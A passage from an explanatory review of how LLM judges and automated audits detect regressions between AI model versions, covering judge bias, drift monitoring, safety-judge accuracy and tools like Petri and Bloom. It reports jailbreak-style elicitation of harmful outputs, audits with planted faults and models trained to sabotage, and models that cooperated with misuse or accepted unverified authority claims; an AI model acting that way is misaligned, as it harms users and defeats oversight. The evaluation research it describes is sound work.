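Li also tried correcting the new version's score with the old version's error rates. On the coding pairs, this raised the average error in the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points and made 59 of the 60 comparisons worse. The judges' median Youden indices were only 0.19 to 0.38, so the correction enlarged every mismatch about three to five times. In 35% of cases the corrected pass rate was below 0% or above 100%, so Li set it to 0% or 100%, whichever was nearer.

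Sampling noise explains only part of this increase in error. The correction multiplied the error by about 1.7 for a simulated judge with no agent-specific error, but by 5.2 for the real judges. The increase also varied between judges. On the incomplete data for Claude Opus 5.5, the error rose only from 3.5 to 5.2 points.

A paired audit avoids the problem. Li simulated such audits by revealing both versions' test results for 80 issues at a time. With those results alone, the 95% interval for the difference between versions was 14.9 points wide on average. Adding the judge's verdicts on all the issues through PPI++, a variant of prediction-powered inference, narrowed the interval by about 5%, to 14.2 points. Basic prediction-powered inference widened it to 19.8 points.

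| | Coding agents | Web agents |
|---|---|---|
| Average comparison error, raw judge | 3.8 points | 4.3 points |
| Average comparison error, reused error rates | 19.5 points | 6.7 points |
| Interval width, 80 labelled tasks, no judge | 14.9 points | 15.8 points |
| Interval width, 80 labelled tasks plus judge | 14.2 points | 13.8 points |

The saving is small because differences in the judge's verdicts correlated only weakly with the real differences (about 0.21). Even with ideal weights, 100 labelled pairs plus a judge would be as useful as about 108 labelled pairs alone. Averaging the three judges raised that to about 115, at three times the cost. Concentrating the labels on issues where the judge's two verdicts differed didn't help (15.0 points).

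The audit's main advantage is its more reliable intervals, which contained the true difference about 94% of the time, against 80% for intervals based on the judge alone. With 20 labelled tasks, coverage dropped to about 90%, and Li suggests 40 as a rough minimum. But an interval 14 points wide extends about 7 points either way, so an audit of 80 tasks will detect a very large fall but usually miss the 5-point fall that worries the housing association.

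### A service judge with a stricter standard

The clearest reversal was in customer service. Li used recorded conversations from τ-bench, in which an agent handles simulated airline and retail customers and a program checks the final state of the database. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o had each attempted 155 tasks four times. The judges, which this time included Claude Opus 5.5, were given the company's policy and the whole conversation, with every tool call and its result.

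On the retail tasks, Claude succeeded in 71% of attempts and GPT-4o in 62%, a gap of nine points. Three judges ranked the two agents correctly but overestimated the gap. Another judge, GPT-6 Sol, wrongly put GPT-4o ahead by 17.8 points, with an interval from 11.8 to 24.1. A developer who relied on that result would have confidently chosen the worse agent.

The cause was a policy rule that forbids an agent to call a tool and write to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule in every conversation, about seven times in a typical successful retail one. Fewer than half of GPT-4o's successful retail conversations contained any such turn. The database check doesn't test for this rule, but Li prompted the judge to assess whether the agent had followed the policy. GPT-6 Sol rejected 350 of Claude's successful conversations and cited the rule in 32% of those rejections. It never cited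 the rule when rejecting GPT-4o's successful conversations.

That is enough to explain the bias against Claude. The published rates imply that GPT-6 Sol rejected roughly 90% of Claude's successes and 68% of GPT-4o's. If it had accepted the 111 or so conversations that it rejected by citing the rule, the figure for Claude would have been about 61%. This assumes that nothing else would have led the judge to reject those conversations, and the reasons it gave may not be the real ones.

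GPT-6 Sol was not wrong by the policy's own standard, because it was judging compliance with the policy, while the reference measured whether the customer's request had been carried out. The housing association could have the same problem if its new assistant started writing "I'm booking that now" while making the booking. A strict judge might then report a large regression that no tenant would notice. Someone has to decide beforehand whether such messages count as failures.

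Combining the service judges helped because their biases were in different directions. Requiring at least three of the four to accept a conversation reduced the error in the comparison to 2.7 points for airline and 0.5 for retail. Combining judges did not work for coding, where they were biased in the same direction and a majority vote still had an average error of 4.3 points.

### Close pairs and broken agents

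In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) of Amazon studied the same decision with a larger set of 25 service agents, which they made by running 14 models from six providers, most of them at two settings. A model played the customers in tasks from τ²-Bench, the successor to τ-bench, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored the conversations. Claude's ranking of the agents had a correlation of 0.94 with their verified success rates.

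When two agents' success rates differed by at least 10 points, the judge preferred the worse agent in fewer than 1% of pairs. For smaller differences, it did so in 27 of 87 pairs (31%, with a wide 95% interval of 12% to 50%). For differences below 5 points, the rate was 45%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Some of this disagreement comes from error in the measured success rates. Each has a standard error of 3 to 6 points, so the true order of a close pair is often uncertain, and even a perfect judge would sometimes disagree with the measured order.

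Averaging four judges left the error at 27 of 87, because they tended to get the same pairs wrong. Letting the judge abstain when the gap in its scores was within sampling noise reduced the error to about 15%, but the judge then gave a verdict on at most half of the close pairs.

Bodhwani and colleagues also created real regressions, which Li's pairs largely lacked. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 12 configurations and deliberately impaired four of them, for example by cutting off replies after a few dozen words or ending the conversation after six steps. Verified success fell from about 65% to 5%. The judge scored all four impaired agents below all eight working ones, so a judge can detect a catastrophic regression. A free check of whether the conversation had finished did about as well on these agents. But that check would miss nearly all other failures, because only 3.5% of the 1,485 failures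 among the 25 ordinary agents were conversations cut short.

People were worse than the judge at identifying failed tasks when they were asked about customer satisfaction. Three raters who didn't know the outcomes scored 150 conversations for satisfaction. Agents failed the customer's task in 57.5% of the 40 conversations rated as satisfying, compared with 57.3% of the whole sample. The agent that stopped after six steps never completed a task, but it was polite and helpful until the conversation ended, and it scored higher on satisfaction than all but one of the working agents.

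The sample included these deliberately crippled agents, so it probably overstates the problem for ordinary ones. Among the 25 ordinary agents, 33% of the conversations that a model imitating a customer rated satisfactory had failed, against 40% overall. For the judge that saw the tool calls and was asked whether the agent had resolved the task, the figure was 20%. Models can imitate human satisfaction ratings well, with a correlation of about 0.85 here, so a developer could validate a judge against people and still choose one that barely detects whether the agent completed the task.

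The choice of model to play the customer also affects scores. When GPT-5.4 replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 in that role, the same agents' success on the same tasks fell from 32% to 21%. A team that upgraded its simulator between two releases could easily mistake that drop for a regression in the agent. Adding impatient, distracted or distrustful customers exposed failures that the standard ones didn't, and average success on retail tasks fell from 47% to 27%.

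Who supplies the labels can decide which agent ranks first. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, examined the same web-agent data as Li and found that Claude ranked first with experts' labels but GPT-4o ranked first with labels from GPT-4o mini. Li reports that the experts' scores for these two agents were only 1.7 points apart, so the reversal involves another close pair and is not a gross error.

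### When the judge itself changes

So far the judge has stayed the same, but its provider may update it without notice, or the team may edit its prompt. Yitao Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, proposes a way to tell the resulting judge drift from a change in the product. (This is a different author from Jiapeng Li, who wrote the coding study.)

The method uses anchors, a fixed set of old answers with human scores. At regular intervals, the current judge re-scores one randomly chosen anchor, and the monitor tracks the gap between the judge's score and the human score. The answers and human scores never change, so a lasting shift in the average gap must come from the judge.

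A team that checks the gap continually needs a test that allows for repeated looks. Yitao Li uses a betting scheme. The monitor starts with a stake of 1, and each re-scored anchor multiplies it by

1 + λ × (movement of the gap from its starting average),

where the monitor sets the size of the bet, λ, before seeing the score. If the judge hasn't changed, the movements average zero and the bet is fair, so the chance that the stake ever reaches 100 is at most 1 in 100. With five scored qualities and two directions there are ten such bets. Raising an alarm when any of them reaches 100 therefore keeps the total risk of a false alarm at 10% or less, however often anyone looks.

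In simulated streams where nothing changed, the scheme falsely reported a change in the judge 3% of the time. An ordinary significance test on a rolling window, repeated after every new anchor, did so in 75% of the streams. Yitao Li calls that test the industry default.

Yitao Li then tried two real changes of judge on ratings of assistant answers. One of them, replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, raised most scores by 0.02 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The monitor detected the change in all 60 runs with 200 anchors re-scored every fifth step, but in only 4 with 50 anchors re-scored every twentieth step. On a second dataset, of text summaries, it detected the change in 50 of 60 runs with the larger set of anchors.

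The other change was a stricter prompt, which lowered most scores and made the product seem worse. The anchors have to reveal the change in the judge before the team blames the product, or soon after. When the monitor allowed another 300 steps for this after the first alarm about the product, it correctly attributed the drop to the judge in 110 of 120 runs, and in all 120 runs on the summaries, where the prompt had changed scores more.

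A more lenient judge is the greater danger in regression testing. A rise of 0.06 in helpfulness scores could cancel a real fall of the same size, and the test would not flag the product. If the judge and the product change together, the method by design attributes the score change to the judge and does not test whether the product also got worse. The obvious next step is to have the new judge re-score the old version's saved outputs, so that the same judge scores both versions.

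Anchors are old answers, so they don't test how the judge handles a new version's answers. In Jiapeng Li's coding study, anchors would correctly have shown no drift, even though the judges' false acceptance rates varied widely between agents. Anchors can also become outdated. If the housing association changes its policy on emergency repairs, the old human scores will no longer be right, and a judge that correctly follows the new policy will appear to have drifted.

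### Judges trained on old answers

Some teams train a smaller model specifically to judge, which costs less than calling a leading model. Such a judge learns from the answers of models available at the time. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, tested how well these judges grade answers from newer models.

Researchers divided nine answer-writing models into two groups by how many of a set of competition mathematics problems they solved. The weak group, mostly older models, solved 17% to 26%, and the strong group solved 42% to 50%. The researchers then trained three judges, with 8 to 24 billion parameters, to pick the correct answer from a pair written by the same model. A judge scored a point only if it chose correctly both times when shown the pair in each order.

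Every judge trained on the weak group's answers did worse on the strong group's. This may be partly because strong models' mistakes are harder to spot. In a fairer comparison, which kept the test answers fixed and changed only the training, judges trained on the strong group's answers beat those trained on the weak group's in every case, by up to 7.6 percentage points. The gain was largest when the judge learned from contrasting good and bad judgments, and slight when it only imitated good ones.

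Updating the judges did fairly little harm to their grading of old answers. Judges trained on strong answers graded weak answers about as well as judges trained on weak ones, and sometimes better. Training an existing judge further on newer answers also worked, and for two of the three judges it worked nearly as well as training a new one from scratch.

Nearly all the judges were also less accurate on questions not in their training data, even when the answers came from the same models as in training. If a developer trains a judge on the questions in its regression suite, the judge's accuracy on that suite will poorly predict its accuracy on new questions.

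These were small judges on questions with definite answers, so the results may not hold for a large general-purpose model used as a judge. The experiment measured accuracy within pairs from a single model, so it doesn't show whether an outdated judge is biased toward the old version or the new one. Singh and colleagues recommend retraining on current outputs. Each retraining produces a different judge, though, so in regression testing the new judge has to grade both versions.

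## Checks of safety judges against human labels

Li could check the coding judges by running each project's tests. No program can establish whether an answer makes harm more likely, so people have to supply the reference labels for a safety judge, and they must first agree on what counts as harm. Anthropic asks whether the model did the right thing for a specific input. That depends on the circumstances, since the same answer about a drug dose can help one person and endanger another.

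Definitions of safety also vary by place and use. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request about alcohol, which is unsafe in many Arabic-speaking countries and fine elsewhere. Accurate journalism may need descriptions of violence that a general-purpose chatbot restricts. Serious failures are also rare, so even a fairly accurate judge can raise mostly false alarms.

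### When false alarms outnumber real harms

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a check in which Claude assesses the safety of each of its own conversations right after it responds. On Claude Fable 5, the check flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, with a false alarm rate of 1%. These rates are measured against another model's verdicts rather than human labels, but they are realistic enough to use in a calculation.

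Suppose 1 in 1,000 conversations is harmful with the old version and 2 in 1,000 with the new one, and the developer runs the check on 100,000 conversations with each.

| | Old version | New version, same error rates | New version, false alarm rate 0.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Harms caught | 78 | 156 | 156 |
| False alarms | 999 | 998 | 898 |
| Total flagged | 1,077 | 1,154 | 1,054 |

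For the old version, false alarms outnumber the harms caught by about 13 to 1, so doubling the harm raises the number of flagged conversations by only 7%. If the new version also words its harmless answers more cautiously, and the false alarm rate falls from 1% to 0.9% as a result, the total number of flagged conversations falls and the new version looks safer than the old one.

Even if the error rates stay the same, noise makes the doubling much harder to detect. At the usual 80% power, detecting it takes about 23,500 conversations per version with a perfect grader and about 290,000 with this judge.

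Zhang and colleagues consider it an advantage that the assessments improve as the model does. This helps catch misuse, the purpose of their check, but it makes versions harder to compare. The judge changes with each release, so a rise in flagged conversations could mean either more harm or better detection.

Developers can avoid most of this by testing with prompts that are likely to draw out harm. If half of 1,000 outputs are harmful, the same judge catches 390 of the 500 harmful outputs and wrongly flags only 5 harmless ones. But this assumes that the judge's error rates are the same on such prompts as on ordinary ones. They may differ, because prompts built to provoke a model tend to produce unusual outputs.

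### What people found among flagged outputs

Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) checked judges on this kind of material in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. They put 100 harmful requests from a public test set to four open-weight models (two sizes of Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 32B) using five kinds of test, which ranged from asking plainly to using software that varies a request many times until the model complies. An automatic judge scored every output, and people labelled only the outputs that it scored as harmful.

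The researchers labelled 2,370 of these outputs themselves and paid contractors to label another 4,272, for a total of 6,642. Each output got a score from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and scores of 3 or higher counted as harmful. When the researchers reviewed 90 of the contractors' assignments, they agreed with 95% of the harmful-or-harmless labels.

According to the paper's counts, people labelled nearly four in five of the flagged outputs harmless (5,205 harmless and 1,437 harmful). The paper's text gives the opposite, 78% harmful and 22% harmless. The counts are almost certainly right, because the paper also reports fewer outputs at higher harm scores.

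Schwinn and colleagues then tested four other judges, all specialised safety classifiers, on 2,746 of these outputs, half of them harmful. The judges' average accuracy was 53% or 57% (the paper gives both figures for what seems to be the same average), compared with 50% for guessing.

Accuracy depended on the combination of test and model. When the researchers used a plain prompt, one judge judged 45% of Llama's outputs correctly and 58% of those from the larger Gemma. Outputs from larger models were generally slightly easier to judge. Accuracy also varied by subject, and considerably between individual requests.

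At 57% accuracy on a half-harmful sample, J is 0.14, so a real change of 10 points would appear as 1.4 points. At 45% accuracy, J is −0.10, and a version that produced more harmful outputs of this kind would get a better safety score. Moving the judge's threshold wouldn't help much. On Llama's outputs, a judge called JailJudge gave a harmful output a higher harm score than a harmless one in 48% to 64% of random pairs, depending on the type of test.

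These figures are probably too pessimistic for ordinary safety testing. One judge had already misclassified every harmless output in the sample. Since judges share many of their errors, the other four were more likely than usual to misclassify those outputs too. One of those four was right 54% of the time overall, but only 17% of the time when the other three were all wrong. The judges are also older and more specialised than the general models that many developers would use in 2026.

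Part of the disagreement may come from the definition of harm. The human labellers scored whether the model was willing to comply, even if the instructions it gave would not have worked. A judge that treats useless instructions as harmless would be marked wrong under these labels, although some developers would prefer its verdict.

### Corrected failure rates

Safety tests of this type often count a request as a failure if the judge flags any of the model's outputs for it. The chance of a false alarm therefore grows with the number of attempts. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs, and its errors are independent, 100 harmless outputs have a 63% chance of producing at least one flag. One method in the study made up to 10,000 attempts per request. A developer who tests the new version with more attempts per request than the old one could therefore make the new version appear less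 safe even if it isn't.

Schwinn and colleagues corrected for this by multiplying the reported failure rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged outputs that people also consider harmful. In one comparison, the method that had seemed best at producing failures had the lowest rate after correction. They also recommend collecting several flagged outputs for each request instead of stopping at the first.

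This correction can only lower a failure rate. It removes false alarms and leaves out any harm that the judge passed. For individual outputs, the full calculation is

true harm rate = flagged share × precision + passed share × share of passed outputs that are harmful.

Suppose the judge flags 10% of outputs and 22% of those are harmful. Correcting for the false alarms gives a harmful rate of 2.2%. If 3% of the outputs the judge passed are also harmful, they add 2.7 points, and the true rate is 4.9%, more than double the corrected rate.

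The researchers also raised average accuracy to 70% by keeping only the 41 requests that the judges handled best. Some of that gain may be luck, since they chose the requests using the same judgments they used to measure accuracy. Dropping the other requests also reduces what a regression test covers. If subtle propaganda is hard to judge, for example, the smaller test may no longer contain the requests that would reveal that a new version has become more willing to write it.

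### Harm that the judge passed

The study provides much information about false alarms but little about missed harm, because nobody labelled the outputs that the original judge had passed. Missed harm hides safety regressions. Suppose the old version produces 100 harmful outputs and the judge catches 60. The new version produces 150, and the judge again catches 60 because the rest are more carefully worded. If the number of false alarms also stays the same, people who label the flagged outputs will see no difference between the versions, although missed harms have risen from 40 to 90.

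Schwinn and colleagues left out the passed outputs because the vast majority were plain refusals or irrelevant text, and labelling them would have used up the budget. Showing that missed harm is rare does take many labels. If people label 3,000 randomly chosen passed outputs and find no harm, the 95% upper limit on the rate of missed harm is about 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. Labelling more of the outputs that the judge nearly flagged, and weighting the results to allow for this, could find more harm for the same effort. This works only if the judge's scores help distinguish harmful outputs from harmless ones, and JailJudge's scores on Llama's outputs helped very little.

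Alloula and colleagues used two datasets in which professional annotators had labelled every item, regardless of any judge's verdict. One has 779 items in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, 310 of them unsafe, and the other has 194 in English, 61 of them unsafe. Such labels make it possible to measure both false alarms and missed harm, although the researchers mostly report measures that combine the two. They also cite 2025 work by In and colleagues, in which common safety judges missed a lot of harm when the safety of an answer depended on who the user was.

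A judge can miss harm when a prompt uses a term newer than the judge's training data. The prompts in the English dataset contain slang or refer to events from after July 2024, around when many of the judges' training data ended, and nobody can tell whether a prompt is safe without knowing the new term. Adding a short explanation raised the judges' F1 score, which combines precision with the share of harm caught, by an average of 0.06, or about 10%. Irrelevant explanations lowered the score only slightly.

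When a developer keeps the same judge to make comparisons fair, a new model version often has more recent training data than the judge. The new version might correctly interpret a harmful request in new slang and comply, where its predecessor misinterpreted the request and gave a harmless answer. The judge could misinterpret the slang too and pass both answers. Explaining new terms in the judge's prompt seems an easy precaution, but it did not help every judge. It gave no consistent benefit on the multilingual data, where most judges could probably interpret the terms already.

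### When the safety policy changes

In their main experiment, Alloula and colleagues tested whether judges follow the definition of safety in their prompt. They gave 13 judges (ten general models and three specialised ones) a standard policy covering five subjects, including self-harm, sexual content and hate. Under this policy, neutral information is safe and more serious content is not. They then altered the policy. One variant made any mention of self-harm safe and any mention of sexual content unsafe. A stricter variant made any mention of the five subjects unsafe, even a question about where to find help.

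On the multilingual data, the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts under the new definitions, but they should have changed more than 15%. Removing the definition changed their accuracy by no more than 0.02. They were apparently applying a definition learned in training, which happened to match the standard policy.

The judges could follow unusual instructions in other cases. Under a policy that defined only ball sports as unsafe, most classified texts about sport and school subjects without error. But when the texts contained real harm, which was "safe" under this policy, the Claude models and a small model called Tiny Aya misclassified 15% to 45% of them. Replacing "safe" and "unsafe" with "class 1" and "class 2" made judges more than twice as responsive to the altered definitions, so they had evidently understood the policies.

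If a developer tightens its policy between versions, a judge that rarely changes its verdicts to match the new rules will understate the violations. Suppose 15% of the old version's answers break the new rules but not the old ones, and the new version behaves exactly as before because it has not learned the new rules. A judge that changes its verdict on only 5% of answers will flag at most a third of the new violations, and the developer may conclude that the training mostly worked.

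When a safety policy becomes more permissive, a judge that still applies the stricter rule can report a false regression. For example, if a version for newsrooms correctly starts to describe violence in detail, the judge will mark this as less safe, and a developer who trusts it may train the new ability away.

Overall accuracy would not clearly show that a judge is ignoring a change in policy. If two policies agree on 85% of the items, a judge that ignores the change loses at most 15 points of accuracy. Checking the judge only on items where the policies disagree is more informative. The annotators in this study had recorded each item's subject and severity, which was enough to work out the correct label under any of the policies without asking people again. A developer with such labels could score both model versions under both policies and separate the effect of a change in the rules from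 that of a change in the model.

The altered policies were deliberately awkward, and a judge may have good reason to resist an instruction to treat self-harm as always safe. The makers of specialised safety judges may even have trained them to resist such instructions. Alloula and colleagues report that Weng and colleagues (2026) tested only four judges and found that some could follow a simpler change from a strict policy to a lenient one. The neutral class names are easy to try, but a more adaptable judge is also easier to mislead with wrong information.

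### Disagreement across six criteria

A developer may also change what a safe answer looks like, for instance by replacing refusals with careful, limited help. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges on six yes-or-no criteria, including whether a response was safe, whether it refused and whether it gave warnings. One set of 300 questions asked for advice or decisions in areas such as finance and hiring, and another set of 56 covered violence and similar subjects. GPT-4o mini wrote all the responses in English, and the researchers translated them into five other languages.

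The study has no human labels, so it measures disagreement between judges and can't show which judge is right. It reports raw agreement and Krippendorff's alpha (α). Like Cohen's kappa, α is 1 when judges agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance.

| Criterion, English responses | Advice: raw agreement | Advice: α | Violence: raw agreement | Violence: α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
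| Safety | 74% | −0.04 | 92% | 0.60 |
| Refusal | 99.8% | 0.40 | 95% | 0.90 |
| Warnings | 82% | 0.13 | 81% | 0.52 |
| Explanation | 77% | 0.54 | 77% | 0.52 |
| Helpfulness | 90% | 0.19 | 90% | 0.78 |
| Cultural sensitivity | 85% | 0.19 | 54% | 0.03 |

The judges agreed on the safety of advice 74% of the time, which is no better than chance because most verdicts were "safe". The judges applied different standards, so the low α was not just a result of one verdict dominating. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the advice unsafe on the ground that an AI should not give it in regulated fields. If the other five judges had passed everything and Haiku had failed about 80%, raw agreement would have been close to 74%. Switching to or from Haiku as the judge between releases would therefore change the safety score greatly.

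Consistency across languages is also weak evidence that a judge is accurate. GPT-4o mini gave a single safety verdict to every piece of advice in all six languages, so its J is 0, meaning it did not distinguish safe advice from unsafe advice.

Replacing refusals with careful answers makes the judge's task harder. For violent subjects, α was 0.90 for whether the response refused and 0.60 for whether it was safe. When the old version mostly refuses and the new one mostly answers, checking for refusals is no longer enough to tell whether the new version is safe. The developer then has to rely on judgments of the answers' safety, on which judges disagree more.

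Judges' verdicts can also depend on how the advice is worded. Across ten kinds of rewrite, such as making the advice more formal or putting the conclusion first, Gemini 2.5 Flash's safety verdicts were consistent only 78% of the time and Haiku's 85%. The other four judges stayed above 97%, largely because they rated nearly everything safe. Some rewrites made the recommendation stronger or weaker, which could reasonably change a verdict, so not all of the inconsistency is error.

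Vishnubhotla and colleagues examined Gemini's verdicts more closely and found it better at recognising appropriate content than at detecting omissions. Gemini rated one Hindi response unsafe because the response lacked warnings, but passed the English original, which lacked them too. The housing association's regression is also an omission. A specific rubric item on whether the assistant warned about electricity should help, but these judges were given a specific question about warnings and still often disagreed.

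### What Anthropic's advice would fix

Anthropic warns in a November 2026 article on safety evaluations that a safety claim is no sounder than the test behind it. It gives more specific advice on graders in separate guidance for researchers who study how AI affects users' wellbeing, issued with a $5 million grant programme. Anthropic asks these researchers to calibrate graders against labels from human experts, report the agreement, consider using a different model as the judge, and read a sample of transcripts by hand.

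Expert labels would have exposed the false alarms that Schwinn and colleagues found, and would show whether Haiku or the other judges applied the right standard for financial advice. Anthropic's guidance also calls for clear pass and fail criteria, with clinicians and other specialists helping to decide borderline cases. These criteria establish which definition the developer wants, though the judge may still apply a different one. Anthropic also asks for several levels of severity, which would keep an average from hiding a few grave failures and make it easier to relabel old items when the policy changes. Including regional slang and coded terms, as Anthropic also asks, would test whether the judge interprets them correctly.

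The advice helps less with detecting missed harm. Anthropic wants researchers to report the agreement rate, but this barely falls when a judge misses rare harm. If 1 output in 1,000 is harmful, a judge that passes everything still scores 99.9%. Reading transcripts by hand could reveal missed harm, but if 1 in 1,000 passed outputs is harmful, a random sample of 100 has only about a 10% chance of containing at least one.

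With a perfect grader, the suggested minimum of 1,000 items for single-turn tests is enough to detect a rise in harmful answers from 5% to 10%. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% takes about 2,300 items per version if the samples are separate. The guidance also doesn't ask for a new calibration with each release or change of policy, so a researcher could follow it and still judge a new version using the grader's error rates measured on the old one.

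## Safety audits that developers run with their own models

The safety judges in those studies mostly graded answers to existing prompts. A developer also wants to know how a new version behaves over a long conversation, with tools and a user who pushes back, and a fixed list of prompts can't provide the user's replies. In an automated behavioural audit, a language model called the auditor invents a situation and plays everyone in it except the model under test, and a second model, the judge, then grades the transcript. Anthropic uses such audits to compare each new Claude with earlier ones, and the auditor and judge are often Claude models too. Biases in both writing and grading the test can therefore affect the same score.

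### From an instruction to a score

Anthropic released its audit tool Petri in October 2025. An audit starts from a seed instruction, a short description of what the auditor should explore. For the housing association, a researcher might write, "Claim to be a tenant's daughter and ask for the code to her key safe." The auditor writes the system prompt that sets up the assistant, and then the daughter's first message. If the assistant looks up the tenancy, the auditor also invents the database's output. The auditor reads each answer before writing the next message, and it can return to an earlier point and try another approach. The judge then scores the whole transcript on traits such as cooperation with misuse and deception of the user.

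In Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), two auditors each tested every model with 181 seed instructions, producing 362 transcripts per model. Three judges from three developers scored each transcript. Version 3.0 followed in May 2026, when Anthropic handed the project to the nonprofit Meridian Labs. Researchers can now adjust the auditor and the tested model independently, according to *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026).

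Petri looks for unexpected behaviour. Once a researcher knows which behaviour to worry about, a second tool measures how often it occurs. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe its four stages:

1. A model reads the researcher's description of the behaviour, and any example transcripts, and works out how the behaviour would show itself.
2. It invents scenarios that might bring the behaviour out, each with a user, a setting and a system prompt.
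3. It plays the user and the tools in each scenario until the behaviour appears or the conversation reaches its maximum length.
4. A judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for the behaviour, and another model writes a report on the whole set.

The headline result is the elicitation rate, the share of transcripts that score 7 or more.

| | Petri 2.0 | Bloom's published benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
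| Starting point | 181 seed instructions | A description of one behaviour |
| Auditor | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
| Judge | Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
| Conversations per tested model | 362 | Three sets of 100 per behaviour |

Two versions that go through such an audit don't take quite the same test. Bloom normally generates new scenarios on every run, although researchers can fix the prompts for single-question tests, and in both tools the auditor responds to what the tested model writes. The comparison therefore loses much of the benefit of giving both versions the same test items. Suppose a behaviour appears in 5% of the old version's conversations and 10% of the new one's. If the conversations are independent, comparing 100 per version would detect the increase only about a quarter of the time, and comparing 300 would detect it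 a little under two thirds of the time.

Some scenarios also produce much less stable scores than others. Gupta and colleagues ran each of 50 scenarios five times and found that scores varied most where the average was in the middle of the scale. A slight decline in a new version will probably appear first in those scenarios, where a single run is least reliable.

### How the judge was checked against people

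After settling the judge's instructions, Gupta and colleagues labelled 40 transcripts by hand and had 11 models score them. Claude Opus 4.1's scores had the highest rank correlation with the human scores, at 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5's at 0.75. With so few transcripts, the 95% interval around 0.86 runs from roughly 0.73 to 0.93. The Claude judges also had an advantage, because the team had refined the instructions by correcting mistakes those two models had made.

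The 40 transcripts cover 12 behaviours, so there are only three or four for each. They are reasonable evidence that the judge works in general, but very little evidence of how well it judges any one behaviour.

A rank correlation can also miss an error that greatly changes the elicitation rate. If a judge scored every transcript one point lower than people did, the correlation would still be perfect, but every transcript that people gave a 7 would fall below the cut-off. Gupta and colleagues checked for this by sorting scores into low, medium and high. Opus 4.1 agreed with people best on low and high scores. The few large disagreements had no obvious pattern, with some coming from transcripts full of jargon and others from borderline behaviour.

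Judges also scored the same transcripts five times. Claude Sonnet 4 almost never changed its score, while GPT-5's scores varied much more. A consistent judge adds less noise to a comparison, but its consistency is not evidence of accuracy, because it can repeat the same mistake every time.

All of these labels date from 2025. Using them to validate the judge's scores on a model released a year later again assumes that the judge's error rate is the same for the new model, whose transcripts may be harder to judge.

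### Faults that researchers planted

The best evidence that an audit can find a regression comes from models with known faults. Gupta and colleagues used hidden system prompts to give Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 ten unusual habits, such as promoting themselves or forming emotional bonds with users. Neither the auditor nor the judge saw the prompts. Bloom then ran 50 conversations with each altered model and 50 with the same model unaltered.

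The elicitation rates clearly separated the altered model from the unaltered one in nine cases out of ten. The exception was self-promotion. When the team read the transcripts, they found that the unaltered model promoted itself about as much as the altered one, so the audit's finding of no difference was apparently correct.

The choice of auditor made a large difference, however. For one habit, in which the model becomes steadily more peppy, other auditors found a gap of about six points between the altered and unaltered models, while GPT-5 found a gap of about one point. Opus 4.1 was the judge throughout and could recognise the habit, but GPT-5's side of the conversation hardly brought it out. A developer who didn't already know the model had this habit would have taken GPT-5's result as evidence that little had changed.

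Opus 4.1 was the best auditor in this experiment, which tested only Claude models. The team thought GPT-5 seemed better at simulating complicated technical settings, but did not measure this.

A habit that comes from an explicit instruction is probably stronger than most accidental regressions. The same caution applies to Anthropic's *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, a January 2026 test of its audit methods on models that it had trained to sabotage the company overtly. Like the service agents that Bodhwani and colleagues deliberately impaired, these models show that an audit can detect a gross fault, but they provide much less reassurance about small ones.

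### What system cards conclude from the scores

Developers publish a system card with each major model, a long document that describes the tests they ran. In the card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic describes the model as the "most aligned model to date on our automated behavioral audit" and reports better scores than Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 on a variety of measures. The claim is limited to that audit, but a reader who forgets the qualifier will take it as a claim about the model's alignment in general.

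Anthropic also publishes audit results that show a new model doing worse than an earlier one. Its next *System Card* (2026), for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with stricter and looser safeguards, reports that Mythos 5.1 was slightly worse than Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour but better than Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5. Whether the new model was safer than its predecessor therefore depends on which earlier model is used for comparison. Mythos 5 is the more obvious predecessor by name, but a customer switching from Opus 5 would have moved to a model with a worse score.

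The overall score also combined improvements and regressions. Mythos 5.1 cooperated with misuse more readily than Opus 5 and was more willing to accept claims of authority that it couldn't verify, but it was less likely to ignore explicit constraints. For the housing association, the greater willingness to accept unverified claims could matter more than everything else in the audit, because the assistant might give the key safe code to a caller who claims to be the tenant's daughter.

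Averages can make a large change look small. Anthropic warns that Petri's scores, which run from 0 to 1, are useful mainly for comparing models, because their absolute size depends on how many of the instructions could bring out the behaviour. Suppose only ten of the 181 instructions can, and a new version misbehaves in 40% of the conversations that use them instead of 20%. If each conversation with misbehaviour scores 1 and all others score 0, the average rises from 0.011 to 0.022.

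Recent models score close to the minimum on some traits, which makes this problem worse. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of the results for Claude Mythos Preview, gives an average of about 1.05 for cooperation with misuse on a scale from 1 to 10. If every transcript scored either 1 or 10, the model would have cooperated fully in about 1 conversation in 180. A successor that cooperated twice as often would score 1.10, a difference that would be hard to see on a chart of the whole scale.

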